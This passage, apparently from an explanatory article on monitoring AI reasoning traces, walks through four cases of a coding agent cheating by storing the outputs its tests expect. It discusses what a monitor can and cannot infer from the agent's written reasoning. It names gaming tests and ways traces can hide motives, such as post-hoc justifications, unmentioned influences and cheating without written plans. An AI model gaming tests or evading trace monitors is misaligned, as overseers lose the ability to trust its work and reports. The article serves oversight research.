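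A model can become harder to monitor without misbehaving more. OpenAI's other tests found Astra more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. But evidence about a model's behaviour is harder to check when its traces contain less. OpenAI warns that similar declines in monitorability in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Four cases

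A coding agent asked to speed up a slow program could cheat by making the program store the outputs that the tests expect instead of calculating them. A monitor reading the agent's trace usually can't tell from the text alone how the trace relates to what the agent does, and the same words can support different conclusions.

In the first case, the trace changes the outcome. The agent tries an honest fix, gets stuck, writes that the tests use only five inputs, and decides to store the results for those five. This passage is strong evidence of how the agent came to cheat but weaker evidence that the cheating will happen, because the agent may drop the idea later. On one of OpenAI's coding tests, innocent traces from Sol raised false alarms partly because they described hacks the model had tried and then undone. The action log would show whether the stored results stayed in the program. Resampling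 from just before the passage would show how often the agent has the same idea and how much the idea raises the chance of cheating.

A clean trace is most reassuring here if the agent would have had to plan in writing to cheat. Even if it needed a trace to speed up the program honestly, it might be able to store five results without writing about them first. Researchers can test this by asking the agent to cheat without a trace. If it succeeds, a clean trace is much less reassuring.

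In the second case, the agent already plans to store the results before it writes anything, and the trace accurately reports that plan. Deleting the report would not change the program, so a test of dependence would find that the trace had no effect. A post-hoc trace like this can still give the monitor exactly the information it needs. Readers of Blackmun's statement against the death penalty would likewise have learned of a view he already held.

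A forced answer or a probe at the start of the trace could help show that the plan came before the written reasoning, but neither would show that the agent's stated reason is true. If the agent says it cheated because of a tight deadline, researchers can remove the deadline from the instructions and see whether it cheats less often. A clean trace from such an agent is more reassuring the more regularly the agent reports its plans. Intervention tests on similar tasks can estimate how regularly it does so, but the agent may behave differently on a new kind of task.

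In the third case, the agent commits early to storing the results and then writes a long justification, perhaps that storing results in a table is a common way to speed up programs. The justification may have played no part in the decision. If the agent also writes that the program will fail on new inputs, that is good evidence that it had this information, but not that it considered the failure before committing. A clean passage written after the commitment is little evidence of how the agent decided.

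Forcing the agent to answer at different points in a finished trace can show where it committed to an answer, so a reviewer knows to concentrate on the text before that point. The later text still matters, because errors there can change the answer. A probe can look for commitment while the agent is still writing, but it may register an early leaning as a settled plan. The action log matters too, since the agent may not carry out its plan.

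In the fourth case, as with the thyroid diagnoses, the trace helps produce the outcome but leaves out something that influenced it. Suppose the program's code contains a comment that the tests are pointless, which makes the agent more likely to cheat. In the trace, the agent works out how to store the results but never mentions the comment. The monitor would be right to raise an alarm about the cheating, but a developer who relied on the trace to explain it would leave the comment in place. Even if the trace showed no sign of cheating either, the monitor could not conclude that the comment had no influence.

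Resampling the trace would not reveal this influence, because every new continuation would still have the comment in its prompt. The most direct check is to run the task many times with and without the comment and compare how often the agent cheats. A probe could help if researchers already suspected the comment and had examples to train on. If they did not suspect it, they might notice in action logs from many tasks that cheating is more common in files with such comments. They could then test whether the comments cause it.
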